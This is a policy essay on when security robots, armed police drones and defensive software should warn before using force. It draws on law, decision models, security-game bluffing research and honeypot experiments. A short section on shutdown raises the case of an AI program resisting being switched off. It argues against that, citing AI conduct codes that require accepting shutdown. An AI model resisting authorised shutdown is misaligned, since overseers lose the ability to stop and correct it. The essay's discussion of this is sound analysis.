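Decoys may also stop working if an enemy sees the same deceptive movement repeatedly, since, as Yammanuru and colleagues point out, the enemy may learn to recognise it. They suggest varying the decoys. That might prevent attackers from learning the pattern, but regular travellers would learn that the robot's first move is not a reliable sign of its intentions. As with a false spoken warning, they would then trust the robot less in later encounters, even when it was honest.

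The difficulty also arises with robots that are not designed to deceive. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, observe that the mental models a machine uses to make itself understood can also help it mislead people. They argue that machines should understand people's mental models without exploiting them to cause harm. A designer could apply this to a security robot by allowing it to withhold its plan from a suspected attacker but not to feint towards anyone else.

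## Can a machine claim the exceptions that let an officer skip the warning?

A robot that hides its plan from a suspected attacker has skipped the warning, and an officer who did the same would need an excuse. The United Nations' firearms principles excuse an officer if a warning would endanger the officer or other people, or would be inappropriate or pointless. If a robot takes the officer's place, danger to other people is still a good excuse, but danger to the robot is a much weaker one. The robot's operators will also find it harder to show that a warning would have been pointless.

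### Does a robot have a life to defend?

The exception for officers in danger rests on the value of the officer's life. It would be unfair to make a person risk being stabbed in order to give an attacker a full warning. If the man in the station stabs a security robot instead, its owner has to pay for repairs. A threat to the robot alone therefore can't excuse using force on him without warning.

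The UN principles allow officials to shoot chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A man who attacks only a robot poses no such threat, so the robot may not shoot him even if it warns him first. The question of skipping the warning arises only for lesser force, such as a Taser or pepper spray.

American law supports the same conclusion, as the law professor Elizabeth Joh argued in *Policing Police Robots* (2016). Courts judge police force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, and they forgive many mistakes because officers make split-second decisions under stress and in fear for their lives. A robot feels no fear, so Joh asked whether courts should accept force from robots in fewer circumstances. She reasoned that if the law treats robots merely as property, a police robot should have no right to defend itself against a human attacker.

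Joh was not certain of this conclusion, because courts might compare robots to animals or children, and some people already want laws against cruelty to robots. But such a law would not by itself let a robot hurt anyone. Many American states punish people who injure police dogs, but those laws do not give a dog's life the same legal weight as an officer's.

Attacking a robot in self-defence may be lawful. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes each case of self-defence by who poses the threat, who responds and whom the response protects, so a person fighting off a robot is (robot, human, self). In American law, the person must reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that physical harm is imminent, and must respond in proportion. Since a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, a person may be justified in destroying it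 over a fairly small threat.

In one of their examples, a tired person is walking home at night while a robot quietly follows at a distance its planner classifies as safe. The robot then speeds up to overtake. The frightened person might hit it and be within their rights. If the robot responded with an electric shock, it would hurt someone for acting in self-defence, when saying "Passing on your left" might have prevented the encounter. The example fits a company's robot better than a police robot, because people generally have less freedom to resist the police, though that limit would apply only if the person knew the robot belonged to the police.

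Zhu and colleagues recommend that robot companies publicly promise to value a person's physical safety above the robot's, even if the person destroys it. This promise would reassure a frightened pedestrian, but a thief would also learn from it that he can smash the robot safely.

A robot can also back away more readily than an officer can. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another man and then stepped back. The court found that he had regained his right to defend himself, because people widely understand stepping back as leaving the fight. Most American states do not require a person to retreat from a threat, but lawmakers could require it of a robot when nobody else is in danger. It is uncertain whether people would understand a robot's retreat the same way, since there are few settled norms for how robots behave around people.

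### When damage to the robot puts people in danger

Defenders of armed robots can answer that someone may die if the robot is lost. Suppose the robot in the station is all that stands between the man and the traveller. If he knocks it over, he can reach her. This is a good argument, but it depends on the danger to the traveller. The operator would have to show that the man was about to attack her and that nobody else could protect her in time. The owner of a robot guarding an empty warehouse could not meet that test by arguing that the robot might have protected someone next week.

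An attacker might also take the robot's weapon and use it on other people. An officer who is losing a struggle over a gun may have no way to prevent this except to act without a warning. A robot's designer can prepare for it by fitting the weapon with a lock or letting a remote operator disable it. A designer who leaves out these precautions is partly at fault for the resulting emergency.

A lock may not keep out hackers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that hackers will inevitably try to take control of armed police robots, as they have already done with police surveillance cameras. This risk is a better argument for not arming the robot than for letting it use a weapon without warning.

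People may use modest force to protect property, but the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, normally requires the owner to ask the intruder to stop first. The owner may skip the request only if he reasonably believes that it would be useless or that substantial harm would happen before he could make it. He may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone just to protect property. A robot that relied on this rule would therefore have to warn most people, though perhaps not a man who was already swinging a hammer at its camera.

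In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court considered a device that guarded property by itself. The owners of an empty farmhouse had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door, and it badly wounded a man who had come to take old bottles and jars. The court upheld an award of damages against the owners because they could not use a device to inflict harm that they had no right to inflict in person. The shotgun fired without warning, but under the court's reasoning a sign on the door would probably not have spared the owners liability.

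Joh suggests that a robot might use proportionate, non-lethal force to prevent its own destruction if a person authorised it. This seems reasonable for an alarm or a bright light. A Taser is harder to justify, because at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used one, some because of health problems nobody knew about. An officer might accept that risk to save the traveller, but saving a robot does not justify it.

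### Programs that must accept shutdown

A program has no body to protect, but it could resist being switched off. Two AI companies address this in conduct rules for their general-purpose models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), Microsoft's draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, generally gives first priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight.

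Under rules like these, a program that defends a hospital's network could not treat an authorised shutdown as an attack, even if it calculated that shutting down would make the hospital less safe. It could warn the administrator that an intrusion was under way, but would then have to shut down.

The case is harder when an intruder sends the shutdown command with a stolen password. If the program is allowed to refuse commands it classifies as fraudulent, it may refuse genuine ones by mistake. The hospital could instead require a second person to confirm any shutdown during an attack.

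### Danger to other people

If the man raises the knife over the traveller, a robot may act without waiting for him to obey, because this exception does not require the officer's own life to be in danger. But a robot fast enough to stop a stabbing after it has begun could safely keep warning for longer than an officer could, so its operator could claim the exception less often.

Danger to others is also a better reason to skip the wait after a warning than to skip the warning itself. A robot can play "Get back!" through a loudspeaker while moving or aiming, without losing time. Silence has an advantage only when the sound would help the attacker, for example by revealing where the robot is.

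Officers who work alongside a robot count as people in danger too. In July 2016, Dallas police attached a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot five officers dead. Joh describes this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force, though an officer controlled it remotely. A specific warning about the bomb might have led Johnson to surrender, but it would have given him time to shoot at the robot or move, and officers might then have had to confront him in person. Whether that danger could excuse giving no warning depends on how long the officers could have stayed behind cover and kept him contained.

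### When would a robot's warning be pointless?

The Los Angeles County exception, for people who already know what they are facing, will rarely apply to a robot. Most people know what an officer with a drawn gun can do, but someone facing a robot may not know whether it is armed, who controls it or what it will do. The robot can also display its warning as text and repeat it in several languages, so its operator has less reason to claim that the person could not have understood.

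A warning may be pointless if the attacker is another machine. Joh imagines police robots confronting robots that criminals have sent. If a police drone is about to disable a hostile drone that nobody is controlling, a warning to the drone would achieve nothing. But if a person is flying it, that person may still be able to land it, and people underneath need to know it may fall on them. Joh adds that permanently disabling someone's robot would be a *seizure*, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires to be reasonable.

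### Should machines use force on people at all?

Some critics think it is unacceptable for a machine to decide to use force, even if it gives a warning first. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), produced with a clinic at Harvard Law School, argues that a police killing is lawful only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort to protect life. According to the report, an *autonomous weapon*, which selects and attacks targets without human approval, probably could not meet any of these conditions. It might misread a face or a tone of voice. People who don't know how to act in front of a machine might also behave strangely, and the weapon might mistake their fear for a threat.

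The organisation draws on Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who thought robots were good at quantitative tasks but limited in making qualitative judgements about human life. In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, wrote that officers at demonstrations should "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

Human Rights Watch also saw little prospect in 2025 of an autonomous weapon that could defuse a standoff as a person could. Of its arguments, this is the one that technical progress is most likely to weaken. AI systems can now hold long spoken conversations, although nobody appears to have tested whether one can persuade an armed man to surrender. Human Rights Watch also objects on grounds of dignity, however well the machine performs. It believes that a machine cannot understand the value of a life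 and so should not decide to end one. A supporter of police robots who cares only about the number of deaths will not accept this, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, worries that a tyrant could use the threat of automated violence to stop people from protesting and would rarely have to carry it out. A study that measured only compliance and injuries would count this as a success, so a high rate of compliance is good only if the demand was legitimate.

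Advocates of using drones against active shooters stress speed and officer safety. Campus Guardian Angel, a company that keeps remotely piloted drones inside schools, planned trials in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026. The drones would distract the gunman, crash into him or spray him with an irritant before the police arrived. A 2026 bill described by Senator Jim Justice's office would have the Federal Aviation Administration run a pilot programme for police drones carrying non-lethal devices in emergencies such as shootings and hostage-takings.

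A gunman who is already killing people is the clearest case for acting without waiting. But if a hostage-taker is talking to negotiators, the sudden arrival of a drone could start the killing that the police are trying to prevent. The evidence that armed police drones work is also thin. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (June 2026), EFF notes that the online demonstrations mostly use stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. A real gunman might fire at the drone and hit people running away behind it.

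Others defend armed robots as long as a person controls them from a distance. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) lists officers' safety among the benefits of remote control, and The Conversation's *Armed police drones* suggests that non-lethal force from the air might lead to fewer casualties. But an officer flying a drone from another building is in no danger from a suspect's knife, and so can't cite their own safety as a reason to skip the warning.

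Remote control may also make force easier to use. EFF argues that a distant officer may feel less empathy for the person on the screen, and critics told Governing that dealing with residents through a robot can be dehumanising. Joh considers robots that recommend force and wait for a human to approve it. The approval may not be much of a safeguard if the operator can't tell how the robot reached its recommendation.

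### American law on armed police machines

The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law* lists seven states that had barred police from using armed drones by 2017: Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Florida followed later that year. Given these bans, Guariglia (2026) was too sweeping in writing, at the end of November 2026 in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that many Americans were realising that no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots.

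The bans on armed drones have gaps. North Dakota's bill began as a complete ban, but a lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry had it changed to allow "less lethal" weapons, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. News From The States reports that Wisconsin's law prohibits weaponised drones without defining them, and describes a bill that would cover drones armed with Tasers, firearms, flamethrowers, chemicals or explosives. A ban on drones may also leave police free to arm ground robots.

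In late November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and there was no alternative. A new California law had prompted the vote by requiring police to list their military-grade equipment and seek approval for using it (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). After a public outcry, the board withdrew the permission within about a week. EFF calls San Francisco the first city to ban police from using deadly force through robots, but wants other cities to ban less-lethal force as well.

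In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have banned making, selling or operating armed robots, with no exception for police. POLICE Magazine (2024) reports that he defended using remotely operated robots to apply less-lethal force to drive armed suspects out of buildings or protect officers.

Lawmakers proposed further limits in 2026:

- In January, a pending federal spending bill would have stopped the Department of Homeland Security from arming its long-range drones, according to Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long range drones* (2026).
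- In February, an Illinois senator introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Drone Safety and Interference Prevention Act* (2026), which would bar private operators from putting lethal or non-lethal weapons on drones.
- In October, an Atlanta councilmember was promoting a ban on the city buying or accepting weaponised AI systems. In WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026), she says it would cover drones that fire Tasers.

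Where there is no law, manufacturers largely set the limits. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does, according to Common Dreams (2022). The chief executive of Skydio, a leading supplier of police drones, said in 2026 that his company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. Axon, which makes the Taser, paused work on a Taser drone after a public backlash, but one of its executives was discussing the idea again in 2026.

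These laws and proposals mainly concern whether a machine may carry a weapon. An officer who uses an armed robot where that is legal still has to follow *Garner* and the other ordinary rules on police use of force.

### Warnings in war and the UN talks

Soldiers have a separate duty to warn, which protects civilians. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), attackers must give "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". They do not have to warn enemy fighters. Lawyers commonly read the exception as covering cases where the attack depends on surprise or a warning would endanger the attacking troops. The second reason is weaker when the weapon has no crew, but a commander can still claim that the attack would fail without surprise.

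A warning must also be clear enough for civilians to act on. In Gaza in 2008–2009, Israeli forces sometimes dropped a small explosive on a roof before destroying the building. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that this was not an effective warning and was a form of attack on the people inside. Like the warning shots at Iraqi checkpoints, the explosion could frighten people and still leave them unsure what to do.

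Autonomous weapons also make useful warnings harder to give. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that users of such a weapon probably won't know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know this can't tell a particular family when to leave its home. A general warning that drones will be searching for targets in the district for the next week is of little use to people who have nowhere to go. To give a better warning, the commander would have to restrict the weapon to a small area and a short period, or the weapon would have to warn people itself before it struck.

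The UN and the Red Cross want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Governments did not agree to negotiate one when they met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those that opposed a mandate for a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons.

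JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Only then will the member states decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

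Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to cover police work as well as war. But this convention applies to armed conflict, so even a binding agreement under it might leave national governments to set the rules for a security robot in a railway station.

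## When should an agent warn before it acts?

Courts and police departments tell officers to warn when feasible, but a robot designer needs a more exact rule. Whether to warn depends on how likely the person is to comply, how likely he is to be an attacker, and how much a delay would help him if he is one. The rule below combines these factors in a simple model made for this discussion rather than taken from the research literature. The probabilities in the examples are invented.

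### A simple rule

- c is the chance that the addressee complies with the warning.
- S is the harm that force would do to the addressee.
- p is the chance that the threat is real.
- d is the delay risk, the added chance that a real attack succeeds because the agent warned first.
- V is the harm that a successful attack would do to its victims. Damage to a robot does not count.

If the agent acts at once, the addressee suffers S. If it warns first and uses force only on a person who does not comply, the expected harm to the addressee falls to (1 − c) × S, but the delay adds an expected harm of p × d × V to the victims. Warning first therefore does less harm when

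c × S > p × d × V

Suppose force would hurt the man in the station as badly as he might hurt a victim, so S and V are both 1. He is holding the knife at his side and has threatened nobody. If c = 0.6, p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, a warning prevents 0.6 units of harm on average and adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the agent should warn him.

Now suppose he is already slashing at the traveller. The threat is certain (p = 1), he is very unlikely to stop if warned (c = 0.05), and any delay helps him (d = 0.3). A warning would prevent 0.05 units of harm and add 0.3, so the agent should act without warning him.

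Neither answer depends on precise estimates. In the first case, warning would be better even if the delay let every real attack succeed, because p × V is only 0.3. In the second, the chance of compliance would have to exceed 30% to justify waiting. Estimates matter most in the cases between these, but nobody has measured how often armed people obey a robot.

The rule gives a strange result when the force is mild and the threat is grave. If a Taser does a twentieth of the harm of a stabbing, S is 0.05, and the two sides in the first case become 0.03 and 0.06. Under the rule, the agent should then shock the man without warning, although he is probably harmless. A designer who finds this unacceptable can give S a higher value for innocent people, but must first separate them from attackers.

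### Attackers and harmless people respond differently

Suppose 25% of attackers and 75% of harmless people obey the warning. With p = 0.3, the overall compliance rate is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.6, as in the first case. Harmless people contribute 0.525 of that 0.6, so 87.5% of the force that the warning prevents would have fallen on them.

The agent also learns from the response. Out of 1,000 such people, 225 attackers and 175 harmless people would still be holding the knife after the warning. The chance that someone who has not complied is an attacker is therefore 225/400, or 56%, which is higher than the original 30% but far from proof. If the station is so noisy that only 25% of harmless people understand and obey, the chance stays at 30%, and the agent learns nothing from noncompliance.

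An agent that has learned so little should not automatically use force on everyone who fails to comply. It could instead wait until an attack begins. The table compares this option with the others, again with S = V = 1. It assumes that immediate force always works, that every attacker who does not comply goes on to attack, and that the delay risk is 0.2 after either kind of warning.

| Choice | Harm to attackers | Harm to harmless addressees | Harm to victims | Total |
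|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use force at once | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Warn, then use force on anyone who does not comply | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.460 |
| Warn, then use force only if an attack begins | 0.225 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.285 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Immediate force does more than three times as much harm as doing nothing, because seven in ten of the people it hurts are harmless. The simple rule compares a warning only with immediate force, not with doing nothing, so it is useful only after the agent has established that force would be justified.

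In this example, warning and then waiting for an attack to begin does the least harm, but only if the agent can stop most attacks once they have begun. If waiting raised the delay risk above 0.25, doing nothing would do less total harm. Even then, all the harm from doing nothing would fall on victims, and few people would treat a wounded attacker and a wounded traveller as equal losses.

### Bystanders and retreat

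The rule can also include the bystanders whom a warning protects. Let B be the expected harm to bystanders from immediate force, and m the share of it that a warning prevents. Warning first is then better when

c × S + m × B > p × d × V

In the stabbing example, setting B = 0.4 and m = 0.5 raises the left side from 0.05 to 0.25. The agent should still act at once, but the decision is close.

A warning can also change the delay risk, d. If the traveller hears it and runs behind a ticket barrier before the man moves, he can no longer reach her. In that case d is negative, because the warning made the attack less likely to succeed. But if she freezes, or if he grabs her because he now expects force, d rises.

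When nobody is within the person's reach, the agent's best choice is often to leave rather than warn or use force. A robot facing an intruder in an empty warehouse can back away, keep its camera on him and call a guard. The owner may lose some stock, but nobody gets hurt. In the station, retreating would leave the traveller alone with the man, so it would be no better than doing nothing.

### When attackers learn the policy

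The rule treats compliance and delay risk as fixed, but both can change once attackers know how the agent behaves. If a robot always waits five seconds after a warning, an attacker can plan to use that time. Suppose c = 0.3 and p = 0.8. With d = 0.2, the agent should warn, because c is greater than pd = 0.16. If attackers learn to exploit the pause and d rises to 0.5, pd becomes 0.40 and the agent should act at once.

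A designer can avoid giving attackers free time by having the robot prepare to act before it gives a warning. The owner can also state publicly that the robot will act mid-warning if an attack begins, so that attackers who study the policy know a warning won't keep it from acting.

Speaking may still reveal the robot's position. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which a pursuing agent must decide when the information it gains by communicating is worth the added danger.

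Empty warnings also make real ones less credible. Game theorists have calculated how many empty warnings a defender can give before an attacker is better off ignoring every warning.

### How often can a defender bluff?

A *security game* is a mathematical model of a defender with too few guards to cover every place an attacker might choose. The defender places the guards at random. The attacker knows how often each place has a guard, but not where the guards are today. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) adds a second stage. After the attacker approaches a target, the defender sends a message about whether the target has a guard, and the attacker decides whether to go on.

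In one of their examples, there are nine air marshals for 20 equally important flights, so each flight has a 45% chance of carrying one. An attacker gains 1 on an unguarded flight and loses 1 on a guarded one, so he expects to gain 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10, and attacks. The defender loses 2 if the attacker chooses an unguarded flight and gains 1 if a marshal catches him, for an average loss of 0.65.

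Now suppose the captain announces a marshal on every guarded flight and also on 82% of the unguarded ones. Passengers hear the announcement on 90% of flights, and half of those announcements are false. An attacker who hears one expects to gain nothing by going on, and Xu and colleagues assume that he then withdraws. On the other 10% of flights, the captain says nothing, so the attacker knows there is no marshal and attacks. The defender's average loss falls from 0.65 to 0.20 with no extra marshals.

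In general, an attacker has no reason to ignore the warnings as long as

share of unguarded targets with a false warning ≤ (penalty × g) / (reward × (1 − g))

where g is the share of the time that the target has a guard, the penalty is what the attacker loses if a guard catches him, and the reward is what he gains otherwise.

Suppose a robot in a car park tells thieves that a guard is about to arrest them, and a guard is close enough to do so on 10 of 30 nights. If an arrest is as bad for a thief as a theft is good, the robot can bluff on 10 of the other 20 nights. A thief who ignored all 20 warnings would succeed 10 times and be arrested 10 times, so he would gain nothing overall. If the robot bluffed on an eleventh night, thieves would gain on average by ignoring the warnings, and a thief who knew this would ignore the true ones too. If an arrest were twice as bad for him as a theft was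 good, the robot could bluff on all 20 unguarded nights.

This works only if both sides can gain by avoiding the attack. Xu and colleagues proved that such messages never help the defender in a *zero-sum game*, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In the air marshal example, the defender loses more from a successful attack than it gains from catching someone, so it benefits if the attacker leaves. A warning in the station can work for the same reason, because the officer and the man may both prefer a surrender to a shooting.

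The defender must also keep to its chosen bluffing rate, even on nights when one more bluff is tempting, because attackers who notice it bluffing more often may stop believing its warnings.

A more serious limitation for public places is that everyone who receives a message in the model has already decided to attack. In a real station, travellers would also hear the false warnings, which would frighten them and, as with a robot's deceptive movements, make them less likely to believe the next warning.

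### Drones that signal to poachers

A conservation programme called Air Shepherd has flown drones with thermal cameras over South African parks at night. A drone cannot stop a poacher, but its crew can call rangers and flash its lights to show him that someone is watching. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a survey of such projects, reports that poachers ignore the lights if drones use them too often. In the best plan that researchers calculated, a drone always flashes its lights when a ranger is nearby, and bluffs at a carefully chosen rate when none is.

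Real drones are less reliable than this plan requires. Their cameras can miss poachers, and trees can hide their lights from poachers. Bondi, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *To Signal or Not To Signal*, simulated both problems with ten sites, three drones and one ranger. As the share of poachers the cameras missed rose from zero to 90%, the defender's score fell by 210% on the team's scale if the plan ignored the misses, but by 12% if it allowed for them. For lights that poachers failed to see, the drops were 18% and 1%.

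Under the plan that ignored missed detections, drones flashed only after detecting someone, and rangers did not check drone sites where the camera had found nobody. The simulated poacher exploited this by choosing a site that had a drone 68% of the time, compared with 19% under the better plan. In a simulation based on a real park, with a miss rate of 30%, the plan that ignored missed detections did worse than one ranger with no drones.

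The better plan sometimes sent a ranger to a site where the camera had found nobody, and sometimes had the drone flash there too. A poacher who saw the lights could not tell whether the drone had detected him.

A security robot that assumes everyone has received its warning could make a similar mistake. If a pillar hides its screen from the man with the knife, the robot may mistake his failure to respond for defiance. Bondi and colleagues did not model false alarms, because rangers can check the video themselves, so their results do not show how often a drone would threaten a villager walking home.

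### Do people respond to bluffs as the theory predicts?

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory on 290 people, who played an online game as disloyal employees stealing company data. In each of 100 trials, a player chose one of six computers to attack, knowing that security analysts were monitoring two of them. Players gained points for attacking an unmonitored computer and lost them for attacking a monitored one. In some groups, players might see a warning that the computer they had chosen was being monitored, and could then continue or withdraw. On average, they would see a warning two-thirds of the time, and half of the warnings were false.

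Players who never saw warnings attacked in 98.4% of trials, and those who saw them attacked in 79.4%. The warnings had some effect, but the theory predicts an attack rate of only 33%. Players attacked after more than 70% of warnings, about equally often whether the warning was true or false.

The researchers' explanation is that players remembered their successful attacks and kept expecting more. But the theory's prediction was weak in this case, because the game set the number of bluffs at the limit, where players neither gain nor lose money on average by attacking after a warning. Ignoring every warning may also have been more fun. The experiment is good evidence that a defender should not bluff right up to the limit, but much weaker evidence that people would ignore a warning when doing so was likely to leave them worse off. No group received only true warnings, so we also cannot tell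 whether the bluffs helped.

*Warning Time* (Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues, 2019) proposes giving fewer warnings, both true and false. *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone* (Cooney, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea in the same game. The simplest version cut both kinds of warning by a quarter. Half of the warnings were still false, but the attacker could no longer assume that a computer without a warning was safe to attack, because an analyst was now watching roughly one in six of them.

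Players obeyed these rarer warnings more often, and the defender lost less overall. However, players who saw no warning attacked more than 96% of the time, so every warning the defender left out exposed a computer. The best results came from machine-learning models that predicted how people would respond and set a separate warning rate for each computer. These rates tended to be lower for computers with high rewards and high penalties.

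The researchers also tried adjusting only the share of warnings that were false. This produced too many warnings, and the defender did worse than under the original scheme. People may therefore start ignoring frequent warnings for reasons other than how many are false. A robot that challenges every passer-by could have this problem even if it never bluffs.

*Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity* (Cranford, Ou and colleagues, 2023) withheld 30% of the planned warnings and added false ones in 10% of the trials that should have had none. The 101 players sometimes lost points on a computer that had shown no warning, yet they became more likely to obey the warnings they did see, rather than more wary when they saw none. They attacked less often overall than the players in the 2021 study. The comparison is loose, because the new players earned half as much per point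 and the team did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

All the players in these games risked a few cents per decision. A burglar risks prison, and a man facing a Taser risks immediate pain, so both have more reason to obey. They may also have much more to gain by refusing. The games are therefore better evidence of how people learn from repeated warnings than of how many people would obey a particular warning.

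### Warning banners on attacked computers

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), the criminologists Maimon, Alper and colleagues tested warnings on real intruders. They used *honeypots*, which are computers set up only to be attacked. Some showed intruders a warning banner after they had broken in, and others showed nothing. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

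The banner significantly shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave immediately or come back less often. Criminologists call this *restrictive deterrence*, meaning that a threat makes offenders limit what they do without giving it up. The banner shortened repeat visits less on computers with a fast internet connection, which may be more valuable to intruders.

A shorter visit can be just as harmful, since an intruder can copy a password file in seconds. Later experiments therefore looked at what intruders did. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) found that a message about surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits.

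*Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) examined intruders' use of commands to look around the system and to change who may use a file. Overall, the banner had no statistically significant effect on either, according to a summary in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*. It also made no difference to how much intruders explored if they had broken in with an administrator's credentials, which give the most control over a computer and so allow the most damage.

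These experiments are more realistic than the games, but they tested a general notice with no immediate consequence, because the researchers let the intrusions continue to study them. A program that displays "Leave now or I will disconnect you" and then disconnects the intruder might have a larger effect. Many attacks also come from automated scripts that do not read messages, and for them the chance of compliance is zero.

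The results suggest that a software defender's warning banner is worth showing because it takes almost no effort, but that the program should not delay its defence while it waits for an intruder to obey. A program can also reverse many of its actions. If it suspends a clerk's account by mistake, the harm may be a five-minute phone call, so S is small. It can suspend the account and explain why at the same time. Locking a nurse out of a patient's records during an emergency could do far more harm, so in that case the program should warn first or ask a person to decide.

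A demand that harmless people can easily meet and intruders usually cannot is often more useful than "leave". Suppose a program flags 1,000 suspicious log-ins, 100 of them by intruders, and asks each user for a code from a registered phone. If 95% of staff and 5% of intruders can supply the code, 45 staff and 95 intruders will fail. Someone who fails then has a 68% chance of being an intruder, up from 10% before the request. The program should still give the 45 locked-out staff a number to call.

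### A graded policy

The rule and the experiments suggest that what an agent announces should depend on the level of danger. The policy proposed below is based on both, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Situation | What to announce, and to whom | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is within the person's reach | Tell the person what the agent wants and that a human is coming. Tell a guard or the police. | As long as necessary. The agent backs away and does not use force. |
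| Someone is within reach, but the agent can stop an attack after it begins | Give the person a full warning. Tell bystanders where to go. Alert the operator. | Until the person complies or an attack begins |
| Someone is within reach, and the agent may not be able to stop an attack after it begins | Give one short warning with the means of force ready. Alert the operator at the same time. | A few seconds, and less if the person starts to attack. Force still needs good evidence of an imminent attack. |
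| An attack has begun | Speak while acting, mainly to help victims and bystanders get away | No wait |
| A warning would itself help the attacker to kill, as with a bomber holding a detonator | Tell only the operator and the police, by a private channel | No wait if force is necessary |

In a full warning, the robot should say who is speaking, what the person has to do and what will happen otherwise. It should also offer an easy way to comply, such as "Put the knife on the floor and step back." If the person does not respond, the robot should try another form, such as text on a screen or a second language, before it treats silence as a refusal. A spoken warning with time to respond takes about five to eight seconds, so a shorter wait gives a harmless person little chance to obey.

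Bystanders, such as the traveller on the bench, need to know which way to go, and they can't learn that from a threat addressed to the man. If the robot can direct sound or show a separate message on the station's screens, it can tell them to leave by the north exit without adding to what the man hears.

The robot should tell its operator what it intends to do and why before it tells anyone else, because the operator may have only the warning period to press a stop button.

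An agent should not bluff about force. In the games, bluffing helped when the defender had too few guards, but the gains were much smaller with real people than in theory. The games also had no harmless players, whereas harmless people may be most of those a station robot challenges. If the robot is not authorised to use a Taser, it can truthfully say that it is recording and that officers are on their way. Flashing a drone's lights over a closed park at night is a more defensible bluff, because few innocent people are there and the light does not threaten to hurt them.

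The robot should also word its threat so that it can still hold back if a man puts down the knife late. If it says "I may use the Taser if you come closer" rather than "I will fire in three seconds," it can withhold force without having lied, though the vaguer threat may persuade fewer people.

An agent that acts without a warning should have to justify that choice by the facts of the encounter. A designer could require the software to record, before it acts, which exception to the warning requirement applies and what evidence supports it. This takes a computer a fraction of a second, and it stops the owner from choosing the most convenient excuse afterwards.

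### What to disclose afterwards

Soon after an agent uses force on someone, its owner should tell that person, or the family, what the agent announced, in what form, how long it waited and why it acted. If the agent gave no warning, the owner should say which exception applied. Investigators should receive the full recording and the sensor data, including anything that suggested the person was harmless or had not understood the warning.

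The owner should also publish regular totals of all warnings, including those that ended peacefully. The totals should show how many people complied, how many encounters ended in force and how often the agent made a threat it did not carry out. If 490 of a robot's 500 warnings in a month go to lost commuters, the public should know that it is threatening people needlessly.

When the agent is software, those with an interest in the explanation include users whose accounts it blocked by mistake and anyone whose data an intruder may have taken. A company may have to withhold some details while the intruder still has access, but it can set a date for releasing them.

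### What to make public in advance

People can comply more easily if they already know what a robot's signals mean. The owner should therefore publish, in plain language:

- what force the robot can use, and who controls it
- what its words, lights and movements mean
- what counts as complying, and how to reach a human
- the kinds of emergency in which it may act without a warning
- the fact that it may act during a warning if an attack begins

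The agent can keep other details private, such as the locations of its blind spots, its sensor range, its exact reaction time and its patrol schedule. An attacker could use these details, and a traveller does not need them to obey the warning.

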